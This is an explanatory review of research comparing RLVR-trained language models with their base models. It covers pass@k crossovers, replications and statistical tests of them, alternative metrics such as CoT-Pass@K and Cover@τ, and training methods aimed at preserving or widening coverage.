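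## What did the comparison of trained models with their base models find?

If RLVR leads a model to use fewer methods, its base model might solve more problems when both get many attempts. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested this by sampling RLVR-trained models and their base models up to 1,024 times per problem. The trained models were more accurate with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and solved more problems with further attempts. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Its pass@k curves became central to a debate about whether RLVR gives a model abilities that its base model lacks.

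### The models and the sampling

For the main comparison, Yue and colleagues mostly used trained models that other groups had released.

| Task | Starting models | Training projects | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
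| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

The maths models went straight from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, to RLVR, so no other stage affects the comparison. The code and image models had already had some fine-tuning, and Yue and colleagues compared each with its version from just before RLVR.

Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. Rarer tokens are never drawn, so some answers that a model could in principle write never appear.

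The largest k was 1,024 on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American maths competition) and 128 on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva. Yue and colleagues drew only as many answers as the largest k, so each curve is noisiest at its right-hand end.

The base models overtook the trained ones on all the maths benchmarks. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models led by nearly 30 points at small k, but their base models passed them at larger k. The base models also overtook the trained ones on the code and image benchmarks. The code results are particularly useful because a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck.

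### Longer training lowered pass@256

Released models differ in their data and training methods, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows the GRPO results on the training problems, 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems, and MATH500.

| Training steps | Training set, pass@1 | Training set, pass@256 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
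|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the pass@1 gain on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, with little drop in pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4 points. On MATH500, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 after 150 steps, so whether the base model overtakes it depends on the length of training as well as on k.

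Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with five other algorithms: PPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. For each, they subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The difference was above 40 points on the held-out problems for all six algorithms, and 21 to 23 points on MATH500. It measures how many problems the base model can solve in 256 attempts that the trained model can't solve reliably in one. It doesn't measure narrowing, because it doesn't take into account the trained model's pass@256. On the held-out problems, the six trained models had a pass@256 of 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six were slightly ahead of the base model at pass@256.

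Three further experiments looked for a way to prevent the crossover:

- **More answers per problem.** Sampling 32 answers instead of eight during training raised pass@128, but the base model still overtook the trained one. This run stopped at 220 steps for lack of computing power, so some of the benefit may have come from training for less time.
- **A KL penalty.** A penalty with a strength of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising, though the incorrect gradient that Shah and colleagues found in GRPO's usual penalty may be part of the reason.
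- **A higher temperature.** Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers had about the same entropy as the base model's. On AMC 2023 this took a temperature of 0.9. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

### Tests by other groups

Several groups have since repeated the comparison. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (*The Invisible Leash?*, 2025) recorded which questions each model solved at least once. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts on most maths questions, and between 1,024 and 16,384 on questions about logic, code, science and facts.

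| Trained model | Solved only by the base model | Solved only by the trained model | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 175 | 48 | 3,404 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 56 | 28 | 3,404 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 86 | 26 | 3,404 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 23 | 8 | 2,950 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 23 | 16 | 2,950 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but the larger ones lost few. The results also varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, and both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40% for the base model. On a few other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at every k tested.

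Other replications found smaller differences. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tested two small Qwen2.5 models on MATH500. The trained 1.5B model had a pass@256 of 97.0%, against 97.2% for its base model, a difference of one problem. The trained and base 3B models both scored 95.8%. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 for some combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it for others, and lowered it slightly on average. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) extended the comparison to factual questions, where the trained models led clearly up to k = 64 and the gap narrowed towards k = 256.

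Differences this small may be due to chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that neighbouring points on a pass@k curve come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't show that two curves really cross. Yang's test instead uses a 95% confidence band that covers the whole curve, and requires good evidence that the trained model is ahead at one k and behind at a larger one.

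Yang applied this test to the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, with 1,000 new problems and 128 answers to each. Each model's estimated curve crossed its base model's between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7B model passed the test, narrowly, and it no longer passed after correcting for the number of models tested.

This result doesn't rule out real crossovers. The three Qwen models were about 2 points behind their base models at k = 128, and 1,000 problems are often too few to confirm a loss that small. For a version of the ProRL comparison with 256 answers per problem, Yang estimates that testing on 1,000 problems would give only a 21% chance of detecting a real loss, and that an 80% chance would require 8,000 problems.

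The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossover, because an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained to reason at length, on the same 1,000 problems with three limits. At about 8,000 tokens, 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the trained model's were cut off, and the curves didn't cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but the result failed the test. At 32,000 tokens, 6% of the base model's answers were cut off, and the crossover passed the test.

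Yang then used 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with the 32,000-token limit and 128 answers per problem.

| Trained model | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Confirmed crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | -2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | -2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
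| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | -0.1 points | No |

The two 7B models might still solve fewer questions than their base models at larger k. Wu and colleagues gave the models thousands of attempts per maths question and found 34 questions that only Skywork's base model solved and two that only Skywork solved. For AceReason, the numbers were nine and five.

It is unclear whether larger models lose less. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that larger models lost more when Qwen2.5-Math was trained with GRPO, and that the trained 7B model could even do worse at large k than the trained 1.5B model. Yang's 7B models had learned from a stronger model's long reasoning before RLVR began, so they differ from the Qwen2.5-Math models in more than size.

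Few researchers can run this comparison on the most capable models. Yue and colleagues explain that OpenAI has not released the base model of o1, and that the developers of Qwen3-235B mixed RLVR with other kinds of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was suitable but too slow to sample thousands of times. Yue and colleagues instead used Magistral-Medium, a Mistral model that was close to the frontier in mid-2025. With one attempt, it solved about seven more problems than its starting model on AIME 2024 and eight more on AIME 2025. The gap shrank steadily as k grew. This supports the claim that RLVR helps less at large k, but it is weaker evidence that the trained model falls behind its base model.

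### Learning from worked solutions

Training can also widen coverage. Yue and colleagues compared two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One was trained with RLVR. The other, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, learned by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which is a form of distillation. The distilled model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while RLVR mostly makes existing ones more reliable. The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

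Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways. At k = 256, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks. The model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, solved fewer on four and more on two. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%, but supervised fine-tuning was ahead with 256 attempts, 66.9% to 55.2%.

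Yang ran a similar comparison up to k = 4,096 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Models trained with four versions of GRPO fell behind the base model at around k = 200, though only one of these crossovers was statistically significant. With 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems, the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while a model fine-tuned on reference solutions solved 24 more.

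Fine-tuning has an advantage in these comparisons because it trains the model on complete solutions, including ones the model would rarely or never write itself, while RLVR trains it only on its own attempts. The results therefore fit the view that RLVR is limited by what the model already samples. Fine-tuning doesn't always protect coverage, however, since Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that fine-tuning for too long lowered pass@256.

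### Does the base model set a limit on the trained model?

A crossover shows only that the base model solves more problems on average at a particular k. Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained model's reasoning ability is bounded by that of its base model. They support this with several analyses of individual problems and answers.

After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on many Minerva problems rose from a low level to nearly 100%, which explains its gain in accuracy. The number of problems for which none of the sampled answers was correct also rose, though the model may still have a small chance of solving them that a finite sample missed.

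They then compared which problems the base model and the SimpleRL-Zoo model solved. The numbers of problems were as follows.

| Solved by | AIME 2024 (k = 1,024) | MATH500 (k = 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 19 | 462 |
| Base model only | 4 | 18 |
| Trained model only | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 7 | 15 |

The base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME, four problems were solved only by the base model and none only by the trained model. On MATH500, the counts were 18 and 5. The AIME result could easily be luck. If each problem that only one model solved was equally likely to be solved by either, the base model would be the one to solve all four one time in 16. Under the same assumption, a split as uneven as 18 to 5 would happen only about 1% of the time.

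Yang's larger comparison had similar results. DeepScaleR failed on 33 of the 1,060 problems that its base model had solved, and solved about 12 that the base model had not. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these, but on the rest its median success rate was seven times the base model's. So RLVR can make some hard problems much easier and others, which were equally hard for the base model, almost impossible.

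Yue and colleagues next tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average of -log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token, so a perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. They took two AIME problems, sampled 16 answers to each from both models, and measured the perplexity of the answers under the base model. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the trained model's answers were typical of what the base model writes. As training continued, the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model fell further.

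Two problems is a very small sample, and perplexity is a poor guide to how often a model will reach a correct answer. A particular 500-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of roughly 1 in 10^40, but pass@k depends on the total probability of all correct answers. Perplexity also averages over tokens, which can hide a few decisive choices.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that most of the pass@1 gain from RLVR depended on a few of the trained model's token choices. They tested the newer Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, where RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This affected only 4% of tokens and raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%. At k = 256, the combination solved 67.5% of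 the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

Yue and colleagues also checked the reasoning in answers by hand, because a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. They chose problems that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for five of six, with one unclear case left out, and the trained model for four of six. The base model's rare successes therefore often came from correct reasoning, although *Beyond Pass@k* argues that success at very large k can still reflect luck on problems with short numerical answers.

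The supposed limit also depends on the number of attempts. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron reported four AIME 2024 problems that their model solved but its base model did not in 64 attempts. On their project page, Yue and colleagues reply that the base model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model, when it always chose the most likely token, got right only after RLVR. Its base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but it was already right 23.5% of the time on average, so these problems were not far beyond its ability.

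Yue and colleagues state their conclusion more cautiously outside the paper. On the project page, they say they do not claim that RLVR can never take reasoning beyond the base model, and that larger models or more training data might change the result. In their NeurIPS talk, they limit the claim to current RLVR in the open-source community.

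## Has a model that falls behind at large k lost ability?

Researchers have given several reasons to doubt that a trained model has lost ability when it falls behind its base model at large k. Some argue that many of the base model's extra successes come from faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Others think that succeeding once in hundreds of attempts is too unreliable to count as ability. A third group accepts that coverage can fall, but attributes the drop to training that stopped too soon or concentrated on the wrong problems.

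### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess at random, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) found that the base model Qwen2.5-32B often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. In a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model assumed that the rhombus was a square and that its diagonals cross at a point on the curve, although the problem says they cross at the origin. These mistakes led to the right answer, 480.

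Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, named for the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. Suppose 10 of 256 answers to a problem end in the right number, but only two also have correct reasoning. The estimated pass@64 is 95%, while CoT-Pass@64 is 44%.

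There were too many answers to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning. They used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, and prompted it to look for missing steps and errors of calculation, logic and concept. It judged each answer three times, and the paper gives separate results for accepting the reasoning if any, most or all of the verdicts are favourable. The researchers also checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

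They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, on five maths benchmarks. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found correct solutions too, and there was no improvement on Minerva. So the paper's general claim of gains at every k clearly holds on only two of the five benchmarks.

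Wrongly accepted answers matter more as k grows, because a single accepted answer counts as solving the problem. Taking three verdicts helps less than it seems to if the judge repeats the same mistake each time it reads the same text. The judge may also reject short but valid solutions, because the prompt treats missing steps as a fault. This could hurt the base model more if it writes shorter answers. In a small number of hand checks, Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning behind most of the base models' rare successes.

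Yue and colleagues found that base models also have the advantage at large k on code, where lucky passes are rare. Guessing is therefore a poor explanation for the crossovers in code, though it can explain some of those in maths. Wen and colleagues cite a contrasting result from AceReason-Nemotron, which reported that its trained model kept its lead on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6.

### Does training reward good reasoning?

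Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to improve reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose the final answer is right with probability 0.9 after correct reasoning and 0.1 after faulty reasoning, and a fifth of the model's responses contain correct reasoning. In a large group, GRPO's normalised reward then averages +1.46 for responses with correct reasoning and -0.36 for the rest, so training makes correct reasoning more likely on that problem.

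The argument requires α to be greater than β, which may not be true if a model can find the answer without its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection. They trained an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR and measured two properties of its reasoning:

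- **Causal importance.** They cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If the probability of its original answer hardly changed, the reasoning had little effect on it.
- **Sufficiency.** They removed the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o mini to infer it, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning was sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

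Training reduced causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than one trained to reason first. Where at least one score ended high, the model trained to reason first was about 18 points more accurate. Both scores improved reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

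These results limit Wen and colleagues' theory without contradicting their AIME results. Yu and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the written steps, while Wen and colleagues checked whether those steps were valid. A model can write a valid argument for an answer it would have given without it. This may also be less common in competition maths than in simple puzzles, because few models can solve an AIME problem without working through it.

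A small amount of imitation before reinforcement learning raised both scores. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both had ended near zero and first trained the model on 64 worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini. After the same reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1.

### How reliable must a success be?

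*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, a measure that doesn't require anyone to judge the reasoning. It is the share of problems for which a model's chance of a correct answer, p, is at least τ. Researchers estimate p from many samples. Raising τ from a low value to a high one excludes the problems that the model solves only occasionally and leaves those it solves reliably.

The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves each of four problems half the time and each of the other six 1% of the time. The trained model solves each of six problems 80% of the time and never solves the other four.

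| Measure | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 20.6% | 48.0% |
| pass@256 | 95.4% | 60.0% |
| Problems with p of at least 0.5% | 100% | 60% |
| Problems with p of at least 2% | 40% | 60% |
| Problems with p of at least 60% | 0% | 60% |

The base model is far ahead on pass@256, but it falls behind on Cover@τ once the threshold τ exceeds 1%. *Beyond Pass@k* proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 - τ)^(k-1). At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight is on thresholds below 1%, so pass@256 depends mostly on whether the model ever solves a problem and hardly at all on how often.

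The paper's main example is a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Random guessing among those values would find the right one within 100 attempts 97% of the time. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. On a version of the task that differed from the training problems, it did much better than the trained models at large k and at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage dropped sharply at a threshold of 2.5%.

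Cover@τ can also distinguish between trained models that have nearly the same accuracy. Averaged over five maths tasks that differed from the training problems, pass@1 was 17.9% for GRPO and 18.0% for its variant GSPO. The GRPO model solved 22.7% of problems at least 20% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the GSPO model. But the GSPO model solved 15.4% of problems at least 80% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the GRPO model. The base model solved 14.9% of problems at the 20% threshold and 1.1% at the 80% threshold.

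However, a threshold can't distinguish luck from a rare skill. A model that writes a valid proof once in 500 attempts has the same p as one that guesses a number correctly once in 500 attempts. With a proof checker, the first model is useful, and its pass@k score correctly reflects that. Cover@τ is more relevant to someone who can't check many answers, and a high score at k = 256 has little practical value for them.

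### Longer training

The Nvidia researchers who developed ProRL, a series of 1.5-billion-parameter models, suggested that earlier experiments used too narrow a range of tasks and stopped before the models had explored enough. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a related theory, in which early training exploits what the model already does well, which can narrow coverage, and prolonged training encourages exploration and widens it.

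ProRL trained for thousands of steps on maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy to keep the model exploring. Even so, in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the second version solved only 48 questions that its base model did not, and failed 175 that the base model solved. The first version gained 36 and lost 163, so both had a net loss of 127 questions.

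Some of the gains look real. Of the second version's 48 new successes, 39 were outside maths. The first version also kept its lead at the largest k tested on three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 points. But on AIME 2024, the first version solved 25 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, while its base model solved 28.

Wu and colleagues also followed a shorter run, 300 steps of DAPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, newly solved problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while lost problems rose from 22 to 61. Pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through, then ended at 66.7%. A rise followed by a fall is the reverse of the order that *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* predicts, although the run was only a tenth as long as ProRL's.

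Sampling luck alone probably doesn't explain the changes. Wu and colleagues measured how well ProRL and its base model predicted solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 problems that only the base model had solved, perplexity rose from 1.70 under the base model to 2.12 under ProRL, which means ProRL gave those solutions a lower probability. On OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL had solved, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. Perplexity is only a rough guide, but in both cases it was lower for the model that had solved the problems.

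Another possibility is that ProRL sampled too few answers per problem. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *BroRL* that ProRL's progress stalled after about 3,000 steps with 16 answers per problem, and that its maths scores then fell. When they continued training from the same point with 512 answers per problem, the scores kept rising.

Their explanation is that small groups often miss rare correct choices, which can then lose probability to the choices that do appear. A group of 512 misses far fewer. Liu, Lu and colleagues simulated a single choice among 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. Over 1,000 training steps, some correct tokens lost probability with small groups, but none did with very large groups. This shows that a run may stall because of its settings rather than because reinforcement learning has reached its limit. Higher maths scores alone don't show that the model solves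 more problems than its base model at large k.

### Training on problems that the model fails

Chen, Zheng and colleagues think the usual training runs are too long. They argue that most updates can't improve pass@256, which implies that a model should train mainly on problems it has not yet solved. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems where a particular number of answers in a group of eight were correct. When they used only problems with no correct answers, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct answers tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of correct answers.

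Ordinary GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. Chen, Zheng and colleagues make this possible by giving each wrong answer a reward of -1 and not subtracting the group's mean. Training then makes those answers less likely, which frees probability for others, which may include correct answers that the model rarely gives.

A model that fails a problem in all eight attempts may still be able to solve it. If p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is 0.05, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, yet pass@256 is almost 100%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it had no chance of solving before.

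The researchers' full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, also uses problems with one to three correct answers in eight attempts, but skips those with four or more. It weights each problem by an estimate of how much a small increase in p would improve pass@k. For a known p, this is k(1 - p)^(k-1). Since p is unknown, the method starts by treating all values as equally likely, updates those probabilities using the eight results, and uses them to compute a weighted average of the formula. With k = 16, a problem gets a weight of 6.0 after no correct answers, 2.1 after one, 0.7 after two and 0.2 after three.

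The table compares it with REINFORCE, which trains on all problems. Both models made 20 passes through the training data.

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Gating, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | Gating, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
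| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method preserved coverage while improving accuracy, but the evidence that it widened coverage is weaker. The gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30, the other differences at k = 256 are tiny, and each result comes from one training run. The method also reduced the weight of correct answers to 0.3. That change by itself left pass@256 below the base model's on three benchmarks and level with it on AIME 2025.

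Stopping early helped too. In a run that used only the reduced weight for correct answers, pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 77.4% after five passes and 73.7% after twenty.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also looked for new successes under ordinary training. On three benchmarks, the base model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but an unchanged model would also solve some of them on a second try. The trained model solved only 27 of the 70 more than once, and only three at least five times.

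By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had not solved, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had. The losses are harder to explain by luck than the gains, because the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times each, and an unchanged model would rarely go from five successes to none. Ordinary training may therefore add some successes, but here it clearly removed more.

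### Adding solutions from a stronger model

If a model never solves a problem, it can be trained on someone else's solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method that repeats three steps. The researchers first sample up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solves. They then train the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. Finally, they run GRPO on a mix of problems chosen to include both hard ones and some that the model can already solve.

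They applied three rounds of this to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model's failures separately. After curriculum training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that the base models had solved.

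The source of the improvement is less clear. The experiments did not include a model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so much of the improvement may have come from those solutions. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues relied on to judge competition solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. A length limit or a strict answer format may have caused many of these failures, in which case training could have raised the scores without improving the reasoning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that a more lenient rule for locating the final answer raised their base model's scores on every benchmark.

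The paper also gives inconsistent figures for pass@1. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 after curriculum training, one table lists pass@1 as 63.9%, while another lists it as 46.1% and gives 63.9% as pass@2.

### Which claims actually conflict?

The results for Cover@τ and pass@k are compatible, because a base model can solve more problems at least once in 256 attempts while the trained model solves more problems reliably, as in the ten-problem example. Wen and colleagues also reproduced the crossover in ordinary pass@k, but showed that it disappeared on AIME when the reasoning also had to be correct.

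They do disagree with Yue and colleagues about how often a base model's rare successes come from valid reasoning. But their samples differ. Before checking the reasoning, Yue and colleagues excluded AIME problems that were easy to guess, so both groups could be right about the answers they examined.

The papers disagree more directly about the effect of longer training, because both sides make claims about which problems a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* predicts that coverage eventually widens. Wu and colleagues found a net loss in ProRL even after prolonged training, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that further passes through the same problems made coverage worse. ProRL's lasting gains on some puzzles suggest that the variety of tasks matters as well as the number of training steps. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters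 on self-contained problems, so the balance of gains and losses could be different for larger models or for long tasks that use tools.

Whether the base model limits RLVR depends on how strictly one states the claim. Training only on failed problems raised pass@256 above the base model's without outside solutions, which contradicts the claim that RLVR can never widen coverage at a given k. Curriculum training doesn't refute a limit on what a model can learn from its own attempts, because the teacher supplies solutions. The weaker claim, that ordinary RLVR usually loses more problems at large k than it gains, fits the net losses in both ProRL and the ordinary training run of Chen, Zheng and colleagues.

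## How can training aim directly at the best of k answers?

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of one answer. Training can instead directly maximise the expected value of a set of k answers. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) writes the set's value as F(x, y_1, ..., y_k), where x is the prompt and the k answers are independent draws from the policy. For pass@k, F is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training on this objective needs only a small change to the usual algorithms.

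### The weight on each prompt

Barakat and colleagues noted that the gradient of pass@k on one prompt is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 - p)^(k-1), the derivative of 1 - (1 - p)^k. Training for k answers therefore only changes how much each prompt counts. In ordinary training, every prompt has a weight of 1. At k = 8, the weight falls below 1 when p exceeds about 0.26. At p = 0.9 it is only 0.0000008, because the chance that all eight attempts fail is already one in a hundred million.

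The weight doesn't depend on how an answer solves the prompt, so a rare method gets no more weight than a common one. In the earlier example, gradient ascent made one of two correct answers more likely than the other. Exact ascent on pass@8 would follow the same path at a different speed. When the policy is right 90% of the time, it would still give the likelier correct answer five times as often as the other. Reaching that point would take far longer, though, because the updates nearly vanish once the prompt is easy. Training for pass@k therefore preserves variety mainly by changing the policy very little on easy prompts.

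### Turning a batch of answers into credit

Nobody knows p during training, so the weight has to come from the sampled answers. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis consider every set of k answers among the n the model has written for a prompt. An answer's credit is the share of all these sets that include that answer and have at least one correct answer. Training then changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to its credit.

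Suppose n = 4 and k = 2, and only answer A is correct. Three of the six possible pairs succeed: AB, AC and AD. A is in all three, so its credit is 3/6, or 1/2. B, C and D are each in one successful pair, so each gets a credit of 1/6. Walder and Karkhanis prove that these credits give the exact pass@k gradient on average.

B gets its 1/6 only because the model also happened to write A. We can remove this luck by subtracting from each set's score the score it would have had without the answer being credited. Without A, all three of its pairs would fail, so A keeps its 1/2. The pair AB succeeds with or without B, so B's credit drops to zero. The subtraction doesn't change the average gradient, because the amount subtracted from an answer depends only on the other answers. Walder and Karkhanis used this version in their experiments.

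*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) points out that these credits are never negative, which adds avoidable noise to each update. The paper's method, MaxPO, compares the sets that contain an answer with the sets that don't. All pairs with A succeed and no pair without A does, a difference of 1. One third of the pairs with B succeed, compared with two thirds of the pairs without B, a difference of -1/3. The table shows all three versions on the same scale.

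| Credit | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Sum over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful sets | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| After subtracting the result without the answer | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| MaxPO | 1/2 | -1/6 | 0 |

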